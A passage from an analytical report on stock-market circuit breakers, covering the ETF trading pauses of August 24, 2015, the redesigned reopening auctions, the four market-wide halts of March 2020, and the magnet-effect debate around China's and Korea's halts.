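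Most of this account is credible because the short-selling restrictions, the futures limits and the pauses are all documented, although market makers have an interest in blaming the rules for their absence. It is harder to know how much more these firms would have bought without those rules.

Meanwhile, investors were sending in market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. In the first half hour, the number of shares traded through market orders was 6.5 times that of an average July day on the NYSE, and 7.7 times for ETPs on Arca. Many of these orders probably began as stop-loss orders. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) describes an adviser, Theodore Feight, whose stop-loss orders were supposed to sell after a 15% fall but sold after falls of about 30%. He said his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes. Sell orders met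 very few bids because, in the opening minutes, the order books of ETPs held less than a tenth of the usual number of shares near the current price.

There were 1,278 pauses on August 24, compared with 39 on an ordinary day. Of the 1,278, 1,058 were in 327 ETPs and 220 were in other securities, but 80% of ETPs did not pause at all. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) leave out leveraged and rarely traded funds. They find that 51% of Tier 1 funds holding US stocks paused, compared with 7% of international funds and 4% of bond and commodity funds. Traders normally value a fund of US stocks from live prices, and many of those prices were missing on August 24. They are used to valuing a fund of Japanese stocks without live prices, because Tokyo is closed during US trading hours.

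### Two funds through their pauses

BlackRock's IVV, a $66 billion fund, holds the same 500 companies as SPY. A letter to the SEC by critics of ETPs, *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, gives its prices:

| Time | IVV price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | $198.81 | |
| 9:30 | $188.51 | Opens 5.2% lower, like SPY |
| 9:31 | About $168 | Has fallen 10.8%; first pause |
| 9:36 | $163.57 | Reopens |
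| 9:36 to 9:38 | $147.21 | Lowest price of the day |
| 9:38 | $179.93 | Second pause, with the price rising |

SPY's lowest price that morning implied a value of about $183 for IVV, so IVV's reopening price of $163.57 was roughly $20 too low. The reopening price became the reference price, and the bands were still 10% wide on each side, which put them at $147.21 and $179.93. IVV touched both within two minutes: the lower band was its lowest price, and the upper band was its price at the second pause. Because $183 was above the upper band, the fund could not return to its proper value without another pause.

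RSP, a $10 billion fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts, was stuck for an hour. It had closed at $76.38 on Friday and fell as low as $43.77. AdvisorAnalyst's *What the ETF Just Happened?* (2015) and the critics' letter list the same ten pauses:

| Trading resumed | Next pause | Time open |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:00 (opening) | 9:30:25 | 25 seconds |
| 9:36:00 | 9:36:15 | 15 seconds |
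| 9:42:00 | 9:42:15 | 15 seconds |
| 9:48:00 | 9:48:15 | 15 seconds |
| 9:54:00 | 9:54:34 | 34 seconds |
| 10:00:00 | 10:00:15 | 15 seconds |
| 10:06:00 | 10:06:15 | 15 seconds |
| 10:12:00 | 10:12:15 | 15 seconds |
| 10:18:00 | 10:18:16 | 16 seconds |
| 10:24:00 | 10:24:15 | 15 seconds |

RSP was open for about three minutes of the first hour. Most of these openings lasted only as long as a limit state does, so the quotes must have reached a price band as soon as trading resumed. The reopening auctions set prices at which buyers and sellers were far from balanced.

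One reason was that Arca allowed the price in a reopening auction to differ only slightly from a recent price, to protect investors from typing errors and brief gaps in orders. If investors want to sell 50,000 shares at any price, but bids within the permitted range cover only 20,000, the auction sells those 20,000 at the edge of the range and the other 30,000 go into an order book with few bids. The price drops to the new lower band and the fund pauses again. The same happens in reverse when buyers return, because the auction price cannot rise far enough to reach what they are willing to pay.

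The recovery also took longer than the fall because the bands narrowed from 10% to 5% at 9:45. RSP's holdings were probably worth about $70 a share at their lowest. It takes about ten rises of 5% to get from $43.77 to $70, but only five rises of 10%. A market maker told the NYSE's researchers that it was "'elevator down' at the open and 'stairs up' at 9:45".

### Late openings, thin order books or the pauses

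Nearly everyone who explained that morning's disruption had an interest to protect. BlackRock runs the iShares funds, 58 of which paused, and it blamed late openings, missing price information and the trading rules rather than the design of its funds. ICI, the fund industry's association, gave a similar explanation and thought the pauses had worked but the reopenings had not. The NYSE's owner ran both the exchange that opened late and Arca, which had 999 of the pauses. In its report, it called the slow openings "at most, a secondary factor" and gave more weight to market orders and to rules shared by all exchanges. In their letter, the critics blamed the structure of ETPs, which they had already criticised before August 24.

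SEC staff were more detached, though the SEC had approved the rules in question. In their note, they listed market orders as one of several causes, while the trade magazine Financial Advisor singled out Arca's rules in its headline, *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. But the staff did not determine how much each cause had mattered, which annoyed several of the advisers and strategists InvestmentNews interviewed.

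The NYSE's best evidence is QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq stocks. All of those stocks opened at 9:30, yet QQQ traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. At its low it was down 17%, while its index was down 10%. A fund could therefore trade well below the value of its holdings even when they all opened on time. Late openings may still have made the problem worse for other funds. QQQ recovered within minutes and was never paused, whereas some funds of NYSE stocks took an hour to recover.

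BlackRock's explanation is also incomplete, because missing stock prices alone should have made funds with the same holdings fall by similar amounts. SPY and Vanguard's S&P 500 fund, VOO, tracked the E-Mini fairly closely, while IVV did not. Cornerstone Research compared the three funds in a study for the SEC, *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Between IVV's two pauses, its spread was more than 250 times its normal width, compared with about six times for SPY and VOO. The E-Mini's spread was only about 50% wider than usual. Traders could evidently value the S&P 500 that morning, but few were quoting prices for IVV.

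Options lead to the same conclusion. When IVV was not paused, spreads on its options were about as wide as those on SPY and VOO options, so options dealers seem to have priced IVV from the index or a similar fund. Across the 462 funds in the study, spreads in the first half hour were seven times as wide as over the next five trading days, and they widened most in the 90 funds that paused. The pauses may not have caused this, because a fund with few bids is more likely both to have a wide spread and to pause. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory and did not try to separate cause from effect.

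Gerig and Murphy measured how much each fund's order book had thinned in the first minute of trading, before most of the pauses. The quarter of funds whose books had thinned most were five times as likely to pause as the quarter whose books had thinned least. Funds in the top quarter for increased trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter. IVV's order book had thinned about four times as much as VOO's by Gerig and Murphy's measure. A wave of selling into thin order books therefore explains the first pauses much better than the effects of pausing could.

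Gerig and Murphy also used a four-variable model to rank the 20 funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 by how likely each was to pause. The seven funds that had paused all ranked above the thirteen that had not. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because the data used to fit it included these 20 funds, and the funds on either side of the dividing line had almost identical scores. The model also cannot explain why the orders had disappeared, though late openings may have been one reason.

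The strongest evidence against the pauses comes from the recovery. Over 60% of pauses began at an upper band, and 88% of those came after the bands narrowed at 9:45. So more than half of all pauses interrupted a price that was rising after the worst of the fall, usually toward the value of the fund's holdings. In addition, 4,059 trades in 453 securities occurred outside the bands just after an opening or reopening, because exchanges could start trading before the consolidated feed had sent new bands.

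The pauses and price bands probably did some good while prices were falling. In their letter, the critics counted 227 ETPs with cancelled trades after the flash crash of 2010, many of which had fallen almost to zero. On August 24, trading paused in 81 of the same funds, and the critics thought many of them would otherwise have collapsed again. The worst fall among the funds they listed was 51%. The pauses were not the only protection, because the ban on placeholder quotes had also removed the one-cent bids of 2010. The critics thought the pauses hid a deeper fault, and suggested that a security that pauses repeatedly should stay closed until regulators find out why. That would have prevented the sales at absurd prices, but it would also have shut investors out of large, ordinary funds for hours or days because of a problem that mostly disappeared by midmorning.

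The thin order books and the rush of market orders very likely started the damage. Late openings probably added to it in funds that held NYSE stocks, though how much is unclear. The pauses limited how far prices fell, but together with the auction limits and the narrowing bands, they turned a disturbance of perhaps ten minutes into one that lasted an hour for funds such as RSP.

### Rebuilding the reopening auction

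Some changes came quickly. The NYSE had previously stopped publishing information about unmatched orders at 9:35, and it began to publish it until each stock had opened. It also decided to stop accepting stop-loss orders. In December 2015, Arca filed to widen its auction limits temporarily, according to the Federal Register. The interim limits were 3% for securities above $50, 5% for those from $25 to $50, and 10% for cheaper ones.

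A lasting fix required amending the joint plan, because the old rules let other venues resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not held its auction. In January 2017 the SEC approved Amendment 12, whose terms appear in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). No venue may resume trading until the listing exchange has reopened the stock and new price bands are available, which gives traders a reason to send their orders to one auction. The SEC's companion order, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017), followed in April, and both amendments took effect that November.

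An exception applies when the listing exchange reports that a technical failure prevents it from reopening a stock. Other exchanges may then resume trading, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. The band at which the stock paused becomes its reference price, and for the first 30 seconds the new bands are three times the normal width. The old ten-minute rule applied automatically, without a report from the listing exchange.

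The listing exchanges also agreed on a common way to run the auction. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016) describes Arca's version, which the SEC approved in January 2017:

1. The auction's price limits start from the bands in force when the stock paused. If it paused at the lower band, the auction price may go as low as 5% below that band and as high as the upper band.
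2. If the matching price would fall outside these limits, or if some market orders would remain unfilled, the exchange does not hold the auction. It extends the pause by five minutes.
3. Each extension moves the limit by another 5%, but only on the side where the pressure is. For stocks priced at $3 or less, each step is 15 cents.
4. From the second extension on, the exchange holds the auction as soon as the orders balance at a permitted price.

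Take a Tier 1 stock with bands of $95 and $105 that pauses at $95 because of heavy selling. Each step is 5% of $95, or $4.75:

| Time since the pause began | Lowest auction price | Highest auction price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $90.25 | $105 |
| 10 minutes | $85.50 | $105 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | $80.75 | $105 |
| 15 to 20 minutes | $76.00 | $105 |

The range extends further up than down because a stock that has just plunged for lack of bids may well rebound, and the auction should be able to match orders at the higher price. Under these limits, IVV's first auction on August 24 could have matched orders at any price from about $160 to just over $200, including the $183 implied by SPY's price. The rule stops the exchange from reopening a fund while sellers are still waiting for buyers, though it does not bring those buyers in.

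The limits also slow a fall that news justifies. In the earlier example, trading in the drug company's shares paused at $95 just after 11:00, when investors thought they were worth $80. Because $80 is outside the range until the third extension, the stock would reopen at about 11:15, ten minutes later than it would after a basic five-minute pause.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that longer pauses in individual stocks would also leave the funds that hold them without reliable prices for longer. They expected the gain in confidence from a better reopening price to outweigh this. An SEC advisory committee had recommended letting a stock that reached its band keep trading within its bands instead of pausing. IVV would then have avoided its five-minute pauses, but a stock with real bad news might have stayed at its lower band with no buyers until the reference price moved.

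The exchanges' new auction rules also prevent brokers from asking to have a reopening trade cancelled as clearly erroneous. The uncertainty about cancellations remained in ordinary trading, and one of the two groups that commented on Amendment 12 complained that the cancellation rules still did not match the price bands.

### Evidence that the repair works

In November 2018, the exchanges asked the SEC to make the plan permanent. They said that prices had been steady after reopenings and that the amended plan had worked well both in normal conditions and in the volatile market of February 2018. They acknowledged that nothing like August 24 had happened since.

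This support is modest because the exchanges were judging rules they had written, after only a year of trading. Also, Amendment 10, which corrected faulty opening prices, had taken effect before the new auctions and had already removed many pauses. Wilson and colleagues believed that such prices had caused many of the pauses on August 24, so a repeat of that morning would probably have gone better even with the old auctions.

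A fairer test would compare how often a security pauses again within a few minutes of reopening, on days of similar volatility before and after November 2017. Total pauses per day are a poor substitute, because ten pauses in one fund and one pause in each of ten funds give the same total.

The design of the new rules is a better reason for confidence. RSP paused repeatedly because the exchange held auctions that left orders unfilled, and the new rules forbid such auctions. But they cannot guarantee enough buyers when hundreds of securities are paused at once and the same few market makers have to price them all. Arca also applied the new auction procedure to market-wide halts, and in March 2020 it had to reopen all its securities at the same time.

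## March 2020: four market-wide halts

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped all US stock trading four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread and governments began to shut down parts of their economies. Until then, the S&P 500 had never fallen far enough to reach the triggers the SEC approved in 2012, so nobody knew whether stocks, options and futures would stop together, or how well the exchanges could reopen more than 9,000 securities at once.

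### What happened on the four days

Share prices had been swinging widely since February 24, when the S&P 500 lost 3.4%. Over the weekend of March 7 and 8, the news about the virus got worse, and the oil price collapsed after Saudi Arabia announced plans to pump more. The first halt came on Monday morning. The MWCB Working Group gives the times and the falls from the previous close:

| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close | News before the halt |
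|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | -8.01% | -7.6% | Collapse of the oil price, more deaths in Italy |
| Thursday, March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | -9.58% | -9.5% | Health authorities declare a pandemic |
| Monday, March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | -12.18% | -12% | More shutdowns, emergency cut in interest rates |
| Wednesday, March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | -9.83% | -5.2% | Falling prices in many kinds of asset |

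Each halt lasted 15 minutes, and on all four days the index later fell below its level when trading stopped. On March 9 and 12, prices rose after the reopening and fell again later. On March 16 and 18, they fell first and then recovered. A second slide began on March 16, 35 minutes before the close, after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. That day the index came within one percentage point of the 13% trigger for a second halt.

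The halt of March 16 began one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 stocks had their opening auctions. The index could fall that fast because, after August 24, 2015, the index company began calculating it from trades on every venue, not just the listing exchange.

### The halt of March 9 from start to finish

At 7:00 and 8:00 a.m., the operator of the consolidated data feed calculated the three trigger levels from Friday's close. By about 9:10, the S&P 500 fund SPY was down 7% in premarket trading, but the index opened only 3.6% lower. Connault traced the difference to stocks that had not traded yet, which the index still counts at the previous day's price. Three seconds after 9:30, all 136 of the index's stocks listed on Nasdaq and Cboe had traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on the NYSE had, because dealers there open some stocks by hand.

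Suppose every stock in the index is down 8%, but only stocks that make up 70% of its value have traded. The published index then shows a fall of 5.6%, and trading continues. According to Connault, a halt based on the current value of all the stocks would have begun at 9:30:01, more than four minutes before the actual halt. IEX, where he worked, competes with the NYSE, but the trading records support his account. In August 2015, because of the same lag, the published index never showed a 7% fall that had occurred.

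At 9:34:13 the feed broadcast a message that the index had reached the trigger. Most other venues stopped trading only after the listing exchanges had stopped and the feed had relayed their halt messages. During this wait, Arca matched a trade of 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq had stopped trading the stock. Connault thought the wait was largely harmless but wasteful, because every venue could stop on the first message.

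The exchanges then collected orders under somewhat different rules. Arca published the imbalance between buy and sell orders from the start of the halt. Nasdaq waited until 9:44:13 to do so, and a burst of new orders arrived in that second. One of Cboe's exchanges rejected orders in its own listings until five minutes before the halt ended. Trading firms told the Working Group that such differences caused some uncertainty at the first halt and less at the later ones.

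A computer doesn't need 15 minutes to run an auction, so a 15-minute halt makes sense only if people use the time. Connault found a few signs that they did, such as moments when many orders disappeared at the same time while nothing else was happening in the market. He also concluded that many firms had programmed their systems for a kind of halt that hadn't happened in 22 years. But order records can't show what anyone decided during the halt, and he left it to traders to say whether 15 minutes was useful.

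The reopening auctions began at 9:49:13. Other venues waited for the listing exchange's auction, as they do after a single-stock pause. When the halt ended, 28 of the NYSE's S&P 500 stocks had not yet traded that day. Yum! Brands, the restaurant company, first traded at 9:51:33, and the last of the 28, the property company UDR, at 10:03:44.

### Gaps between stocks, options and futures

On each of the four days, NYSE staff opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearinghouses before the index reached the trigger. CME, which relies on this call, manually stopped futures trading about one minute after each halt began. In the meantime, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts, including options on futures, which is very little for this market. High-frequency traders alone traded about six times as many in 15 seconds during the flash crash.

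The options exchanges halted trading in about 900,000 separate options automatically, but not instantly. They later cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the options data feed after the four halts had begun, about 4,800 of them on Nasdaq's options exchanges. CME did not cancel any trades.

This difference could leave a trader with only one side of a hedged position. Suppose a market maker sells put options, which pay the buyer if the market falls, and sells futures a moment later to offset the risk. If both trades take place just after a halt begins, the options exchange cancels the options trade, but CME lets the futures trade stand. The market maker now holds an unintended bet on falling prices and can't close it for 15 minutes. The sums in March 2020 were probably small, but such broken hedges had frightened traders in October 1987, and they would matter more if a halt began during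 heavier trading.

A larger price gap appeared before the stock market opened. Before each of the three morning halts, the E-Mini fell to CME's overnight limit, 5% below the previous close, and stayed there. SPY had no such limit. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, found that the two prices drifted more than 2% apart, although both follow the same 500 stocks. SPY's share of their combined trading rose from 4% to 20%. Each time CME lifted the limit at 9:30, the E-Mini dropped to the price implied by SPY.

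Optiver trades both products and earns more when they stay open, but its account of the prices is hard to dispute. Its estimates of the drop in overall trading are less useful because they range from half to about 95%. The limit removed the market's usual guide to opening prices on the mornings when traders most needed one, much as CME's five-minute pause had done in August 2015. Traders with access to SPY could use it instead, but those who could trade only futures had to wait.

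### The exchanges' verdict on their own rule

In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the halts. They formed the Working Group with advisers from six large firms: the fund manager BlackRock, the bank Morgan Stanley, and the trading firms Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu. The group compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the rest of the turbulent period from February 24 to May 1:

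| Measure | Finding for the days with halts |
|---|---|
| Volatility of quotes from one second to the next | Very high at first, then close to the level of the turbulent weeks after the reopening auctions |
| The same measure for ETPs | Mostly close to January levels after the auctions, with brief jumps around midday on March 12 and 18 |
| Number of shares at the best bid and ask | Low in early trading, but close to January levels in most groups just before the halt of March 18 |
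| Size of auctions | Reopening auctions smaller than ordinary opening auctions; the two together about as large as a January opening |
| Speed of reopening | Every S&P 500 stock open within 15 minutes of the end of the halt |

The Working Group concluded in March 2021 that the halts appeared to have succeeded in "calming volatility in the market, without causing harm". There is fairly good evidence that they caused no obvious harm, since exchanges stopped and restarted trading on time and no large stock stayed shut for long.

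The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker, and the group's summary overstates it. The group wrote in the summary that volatility settled at levels similar to those of January, but in its detailed analysis it reported this only for ETPs. Overall, volatility fell only to the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts.

The auctions on the halt days were also arguably small given how much investors wanted to trade. Before the opening on those days, investors traded roughly five to nine times as many SPY shares as in January, yet the opening and reopening auctions together were on average as large as a January opening. The group cited the size of the auctions as evidence that buyers and sellers had not disappeared. In almost every category of securities, the five most active firms made up a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, so an orderly restart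 depended heavily on a few firms choosing to take part.

Just before 1:00 p.m. on March 18, prices had been falling for two hours, but the number of shares on offer at the best prices was about normal for January in most groups of securities. The Brady report argued for planned halts because the market might otherwise stop by itself. The market did not seem close to that on March 18, which raises doubts about the purpose of the halt, so it can be justified only by the time it gave people to think.

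#### A first test of the new reopening auctions

One comparison in the report is more persuasive because it covers securities that reopened on the same days under different rules. Arca and one of Cboe's exchanges already used the auction limits introduced after August 24, 2015, but Nasdaq did not yet use them after market-wide halts. Across the four days, ETPs that reopened under the new limits were less likely to pause again within five or 30 minutes than ETPs that reopened without them.

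The designers of the limits had hoped for this result, and Nasdaq has since adopted the limits. The test is imperfect because different kinds of funds may list on different exchanges, but it is better evidence than the exchanges had in 2018.

Most of the pauses that followed the reopenings came at the upper price band, except on March 18, when pauses at the upper and lower bands were about equally common. The price had usually dropped too far during or before the auction and then bounced back. Pauses were most frequent on March 16, when hardly any stocks had traded before the halt and traders had the least information to guide them.

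Three S&P 500 stocks were in a trading pause when the first halt began, none were before the second or third, and one was before the fourth. With so few stocks paused, the halts did not settle a concern from 2012 that pauses in many stocks could keep the index from showing a crash.

### Comparing the halts with no halt

The Working Group could not determine whether the halts calmed prices, because it had no comparison showing what prices would have done without them. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, usually the most volatile part of the day, so volatility would normally have been lower half an hour later even without a halt.

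The closest comparison day is March 11, when the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07%, just short of the trigger, and then stopped falling without a halt. One day proves little, but it shows that a steep fall could end without a halt even in those two weeks.

Scott Bauguess, a finance scholar in Texas, judged the halts favourably in *Financial Markets Functioning Well in a Pandemic* (2020), written on March 15, after the first two. He argued that prices had been falling sharply before each halt and moved in both directions afterward, and that the second halt closely resembled the first. He acknowledged that nobody could know what would have happened without the halts. He relied heavily on the repeated pattern, but it did not hold for the next two halts, when prices fell after trading resumed.

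Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the halts, using a method called difference in differences. If spreads widen by 10 cents after a halt, and by 6 cents over the same stretch of time in a comparison group that had no halt, the method attributes the remaining 4 cents to the halt. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved alike, and such a comparison group is hard to find because a market-wide halt stops trading in every US stock. The comparison has to come from elsewhere, such as other days or other markets, and few other days were much like those four.

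Li and Yao found that the halts made prices more volatile and spreads wider immediately after trading resumed. But investors also traded more, and they bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. On balance, Li and Yao thought the halts had helped to stabilise the market. That judgement depends on how one weighs the extra buying against the higher trading costs, which would have mattered more to a fund that had to sell at 9:50, just after a reopening.

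*Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade group, reached a more favourable result. It compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with others just outside it. After the halts, on average, returns steadied, trading became cheaper, selling pressure eased and prices reflected information better. The results were much the same for both groups, so trading by index funds does not seem to have changed the effect of the halts. The study also found no sign of a magnet effect before the halts.

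These results compare conditions before and after a halt, so they have the same weakness as the European study for ESMA. Prices would probably have calmed somewhat even without a halt. On March 16 there was only one second of regular trading before the halt. On March 9 and 12 the minutes before the halt were the first of the trading day, when spreads are usually wide, and spreads would probably have narrowed by 10 a.m. anyway.

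This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about trading costs. Spreads can be narrower than they were during the plunge and still wider than they would have been without a halt. Li and Yao's comparison is closer to the question regulators face, even if their estimate is uncertain.

The federation's researchers also compared the market-wide halts with pauses in single stocks. Selling pressure fell more after the market-wide halts, but market makers and other liquidity providers were more reluctant to return. Their reluctance is plausible because a market maker can still hedge with other stocks or a fund when one stock is paused, but has nothing to trade during a market-wide halt.

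### Single-stock pauses in the same months

On February 24, 2020, the day the turmoil began, the exchanges happened to stop doubling the width of single-stock price bands at the opening. Nobody can therefore tell how many of that spring's single-stock pauses were due to the narrower bands and how many to the virus.

In *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), Claudia Moise, who had earlier written the critical SEC study of price bands with Flaherty, studied the pauses from January to April 2020, excluding the market-wide halts. She counted the days on which each large stock or fund in Tier 1 entered a limit state at its lower band. The total across these securities rose from 10 in the last four months of 2019 to 836 in the first four months of 2020.

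She then asked what prices did after the pauses:

| Securities | Cases studied | Price reversed after the pause | Price kept moving the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 311 | 76% | 24% |
| Tier 2 | 2,539 | 79% | 21% |
| S&P 500 stocks only | 55 | 85% | 15% |

As with large stocks in 2014, most of these pauses seem to have come during a shortage of orders rather than a response to news, but the new figures are based on far more cases. Moise recommended a longer limit state for Tier 2 to give buyers more time to arrive before trading stopped.

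She also found that trading was more expensive when securities paused, and that in Tier 2 prices were less efficient. She compared securities that paused after entering a limit or straddle state with securities that entered one but did not pause. The two groups probably differed before any pause, since a stock that finds no buyer in 15 seconds is harder to sell than one that finds a buyer in two. She also averaged trading costs over the whole day, which mixes trades made before a pause with trades made after it. So the higher costs may be a cause of the pauses as much as a result.

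#### Jumps in SPY

Moise also looked at what happens to SPY when stocks in the index pause. SPY keeps trading, and its price may jump when the stocks reopen. To separate jumps from ordinary volatility, she compared two measures of a day's price changes, using the return r in each five-minute interval j:

jump volatility = Σ rⱼ² − (π/2) × Σ |rⱼ| × |rⱼ₋₁|

The first sum squares each return, so one big move makes it large. The second multiplies each return by the one before it, so a single big move next to small ones adds much less. For four returns of 0.1%, 0.1%, 2% and 0.1%, the first sum is 4.03 and the second term is about 0.64, which leaves about 3.39 as the jump. If all four returns were about the same size, the two terms would roughly cancel.

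SPY's price jumped more on days when more S&P 500 stocks paused. Each additional pause was associated with a 0.53 increase in SPY's jump volatility, or 0.16 after Moise controlled for the volatility that options traders expected that day. Turbulent days had both more pauses and more jumps, which explains more than two thirds of the association and may explain some of the rest. The pattern is still consistent with the trouble ETPs had on August 24, 2015, and it is one reason Moise asked for closer coordination between stocks and derivatives such as futures and options.

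Her broadest conclusion was that circuit breakers had prevented crashes during the pandemic. Her data can't support this, because they exclude the market-wide halts and contain no market without pauses. Chester Spatt, the SEC's chief economist from 2004 to 2007, was more sceptical. In his discussion of her paper, Spatt (2023) asked whether a pause helps at all if prices mostly come back afterwards. He also pointed out that regulators had designed these rules after a handful of extreme days, which may not resemble the next one.

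### Whether to halt trading at the opening

Spatt singled out the delayed openings of March 2020 as "useless" and asked whether they had helped to avoid a crash. The clearest example is the halt of March 16, which began one second into the trading day and lasted 15 minutes. Investors had known since Sunday evening that prices would open far lower, so they had already had many hours to consider the news.

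Optiver similarly complained that stocks had gone through two auctions within 15 minutes, one at the opening and one after the halt. This is wrong for most S&P 500 stocks, which had not yet had an opening auction when the halt began and so had only one auction, 15 minutes late.

Optiver proposed measuring falls from the opening price instead of the previous close, with triggers of perhaps 4%, 8% and 12%. If the market opened 9% lower, trading would continue until prices had fallen another 4%, or about 12.6% in all. This would be difficult because the index has no complete opening price until its last stock has traded, which happened at 10:03 on March 9.

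A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms met through the spring of 2020 and considered other changes: starting the rule at 9:45, using a wider trigger for the first 15 minutes, or skipping the first halt if futures were already down 7% before the opening. After March 9, several members doubted that such early halts made sense, but they changed their minds as the later halts went smoothly. The task force kept the rule because the opening is often the most volatile time of the day, a future crash might begin with news at 9:29, and traders now knew how the existing rule worked.

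Familiarity is a decent reason to keep a rule when the alternative is untested. Early halts also prevent a repeat of August 2015, when ETPs traded while many of their stocks were still closed. The March 9 halt did this only partly, since it came after four minutes of trading and ended before 28 stocks had opened. It is hard to see any benefit from the March 16 halt, or much harm beyond the delay.

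### Changes from 2020 to 2022

CME adopted two of the task force's proposals on October 12, 2020. It widened the overnight limit on stock index futures from 5% to 7%, so that traders can see before the opening whether stocks are heading for a halt. It also added a 3.5% limit that moves with the market within that range. At the worst moments in March 2020, even a 7% limit would have been too narrow, because SPY was trading more than two percentage points below futures that were stuck at their 5% limit, which means it was down more than 7%.

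CME's other change was to reopen futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before stocks. This gives traders a live price for the whole market when they enter orders for the reopening auctions in stocks. But for those five minutes, futures are the only large market open for trading exposure to US stocks, and everyone who urgently wants to sell may go there. In October 1987, a halt in futures had eased some of the selling in stocks, and a halt in stocks could well increase selling in futures. The Working Group expected the change to produce better prices and kept the halt at 15 minutes.

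The exchanges had also found two problems with the rule that ends the day's trading after a 20% fall. While preparing a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for opening the next morning. The data feed would have rejected some closing prices on the day of the halt. They corrected both problems in March 2020, when the market came closest to a 20% one-day fall.

The Working Group made four recommendations in 2021:

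- Make the rules of 2012 permanent without changes.
- Have an independent company calculate a second version of the S&P 500, since the index company's three data centres all belonged to the same firm.
- Reduce the number of trades that exchanges report after a halt has begun.
- Require the most important trading firms to take part in a test at least once a year and to confirm that they can receive halt messages and send orders for the reopening.

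The rules became permanent in 2022 and made testing compulsory. Before then, only the NYSE had required such tests of its members. None of the four recommendations addressed the minute that CME needed to stop futures by hand. The late trades were few, but the conference call is a weak point in a system that otherwise stops thousands of securities in a fraction of a second.

### The sell-offs of 2025 and 2026

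US stock markets appear to have had no market-wide halt since March 18, 2020. They came closest in April 2025. On April 4 the S&P 500 closed 5.97% lower, about one percentage point short of the first trigger.

The index next fell more than 4% on November 5, 2026, when investors sold shares linked to artificial intelligence. At its lowest it was down 4.40%, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安*, 2026). It lost 3.7% on November 20 (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026) and another 1.47% on December 4 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

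Under the triggers of October 1997, the first halt would have come at a fall of about 4.5%, and the decline on November 5 would have nearly triggered it. Under the current triggers, trading continued as usual that day, without a market-wide halt. The early reopening of futures, the largest change since March 2020, has not yet been used in a real halt.

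## China in 2016 and Korea in 2026: whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

The American sell-off of November 5, 2026 spread to Seoul overnight. Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% the next morning, and the exchange stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., its tenth halt of the year. Korea has kept its halt rule through all ten. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. By then, many commentators had concluded that the halts were making prices fall faster. This is called a magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up selling. SEC staff had considered it plausible but unproven for the second halt of October 1997.

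### Selling early to avoid being locked in

A large seller normally spreads a sale over time, because selling everything at once drives the price down. Suppose a fund needs to sell 2,000 shares, and the price it gets falls by $1 for every 1,000 shares it sells at once. If it sells half now and half an hour later, after new buyers have arrived, it loses $1 a share, or $2,000 in all. If it sells everything now, it loses $2 a share, or $4,000.

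Now suppose trading may halt within the hour, and that being stuck with the second 1,000 shares would cost the fund $10,000. Spreading the sale is still cheaper unless the chance of a halt exceeds about 22%. Above that, the fund does better to sell everything now, which pushes the price down by $2 instead of $1. The larger drop moves the price closer to the level that triggers a halt and gives other sellers the same reason to hurry.

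Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, worked out this argument in a model with two trading periods. The traders have no special information but must buy or sell for their own reasons. Without a circuit breaker, they divide their trades between the two periods. With one, they make some trades earlier when the price nears the trigger, even though this costs them more. Prices then swing more widely, and a halt becomes more likely.

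Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers two linked markets, one large and one small. Some traders move from the large market to the small one, so volatility falls in the large market and rises in the small one. A regulator who looked only at the large market could conclude that the rule was working.

Other theories predict that a circuit breaker will slow a fall. Subrahmanyam describes several in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a later review for the British government. Traders with good information may place smaller orders near the trigger to avoid setting off the halt, although this also widens spreads for small investors. In models by Greenwald and Stein and by Kodres and O'Brien, buyers stay away from a falling market because they don't know what price they will get, and a halt followed by an auction brings them back by removing that uncertainty. Traders who expect this may fear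 a halt less than continued trading.

### A market in which everyone foresees the halt

Subrahmanyam's model assumes that traders have to trade, whatever the price. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, got a magnet effect without that assumption. Their model covers one trading day and one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the day. The expected dividend moves up and down at random. The two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists, know each other's views and can lend to each other. Nobody has private information, and trading costs nothing. If the price falls by a set percentage from the opening price, the market closes for the rest of the day.

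The effect arises in four steps:

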